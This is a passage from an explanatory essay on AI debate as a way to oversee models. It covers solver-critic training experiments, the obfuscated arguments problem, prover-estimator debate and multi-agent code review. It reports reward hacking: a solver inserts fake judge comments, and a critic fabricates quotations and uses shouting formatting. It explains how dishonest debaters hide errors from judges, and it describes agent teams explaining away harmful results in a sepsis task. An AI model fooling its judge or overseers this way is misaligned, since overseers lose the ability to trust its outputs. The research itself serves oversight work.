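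Debate may help human judges even where it doesn't help weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't significantly improve it. AI judges didn't benefit significantly from debate, even when several voted.

### Training a solver against a critic

Experiments on AI debate test whether it helps a judge, but debaters can also learn during training what the judge gets wrong. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to argue for assigned answers about stories, and the judge became more accurate.

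Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that is closer to how developers might use debate. They trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. A weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

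Without a critic, the solver began inserting fake comments from the judge or an opponent into its solutions. This artifact appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and later in nearly all of them. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

With a critic, the solver didn't develop this habit. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. It then stayed near the peak instead of falling, which matters because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

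Part of the difference may be due to slower training. Debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver may have taken longer to find ways to fool the judge. A baseline with the same learning rate would help settle this.

The critic developed artifacts of its own. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms became much longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The critic also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it was rewarded only for votes against the solver. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained this way will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

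Weakening the judge made the problem worse. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and used bold text and capitals. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and improved the solver's accuracy. But the solver's replies also used bold text, capitals and accusations, consistent with the simple model's prediction that both sides adopt the same tricks when b is positive.

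In another test, the researchers froze the solver and trained the critic with the correct answers, and the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could learn to detect many flaws, so the harder step was persuading the judge that they were there.

Training the critic alongside the solver seems to have been essential, because preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. But Kenton and colleagues also cite an experiment that selected the best of several outputs instead of training the models, in which optimizing the critic added little. In another experiment they cite, on easier problems, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

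### Errors that neither debater can locate

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. In the example with prime numbers, the opponent has to know which half contains the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what happens when it doesn't, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. The debater divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but to find it, the opponent would have to factor the number, which can be infeasible.

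The judge can't easily tell a long argument with one hidden error from an honest one. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, an opponent who challenges ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. An opponent who misses it can say only that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks turns out to be right.

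Barnes and Christiano found the problem in human debates about physics. A dishonest debater would pick a claim that sounded relevant, would support the wrong answer if true, and had about an even chance of being true. Repeating this produced a long argument with errors that were very hard to find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could do this for every physics question they studied.

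A critic can point to padding or a misplaced list, so obfuscation mainly makes errors in reasoning harder to expose. But if long, intricate arguments tend to win debates, a policy could learn to write them whenever it is wrong, making them a systematic artifact that debate encourages.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial solution. One model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. It breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains. The prover wins the size of the estimator's error if it bet in the right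 direction and loses the same amount if it didn't. Before the final round, this error is measured using the estimator's probabilities for the next set of subclaims in place of a human verdict.

Suppose that an argument has ten subclaims, that one is false, and that neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing from obfuscation. If all ten subclaims were true and the prover could tell, it would gain 0.1 every time.

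Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can earn a positive average reward against any estimator, under two main assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and its argument must be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ. (The original definition of stability contained an error, which a revision in July 2026 corrected.)

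A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each can add up to 10%. A majority vote is more robust. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the conclusion that most studies support it has a ρ of 4.

The size of ρ matters because an honest prover's guaranteed reward is only

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

where d is the depth of the argument. At a depth of 3, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's possible gains below this amount, and in the proof its computing cost grows with the inverse square of that margin. Going from a ρ of 4 to 10 therefore raises the cost about 1,500-fold. The cost also contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

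The estimator can withstand a wrong argument even if the argument is unstable, but this protection also makes the protocol reject correct arguments that have no stable version. The protocol treats the final human judgments as the truth, so an output could still win because of an artifact that people mistake for quality.

The guarantee applies to the best strategies, which training may not find. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long stories. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative debates. But both started from a language model with only 1 billion parameters, which before training sometimes failed even to state a valid probability. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how the method would work with capable models.

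### Agents that review one another's work

Some developers have models criticize each other without training them to debate. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this on teams of one manager and eight programmers, all agents using the same Anthropic model. In one task, they built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

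Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6.

The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each piece of work. They tried review by separate reviewers, by other coders, and by the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

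Part of the problem was that agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they did find harmful results, they more often ignored them, explained them away or treated them as someone else's responsibility. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of meeting them.

Unlike debaters, the reviewers in these teams earned no reward for finding a fault. Neither did the coder in charge of safety, but it was explicitly responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any file.
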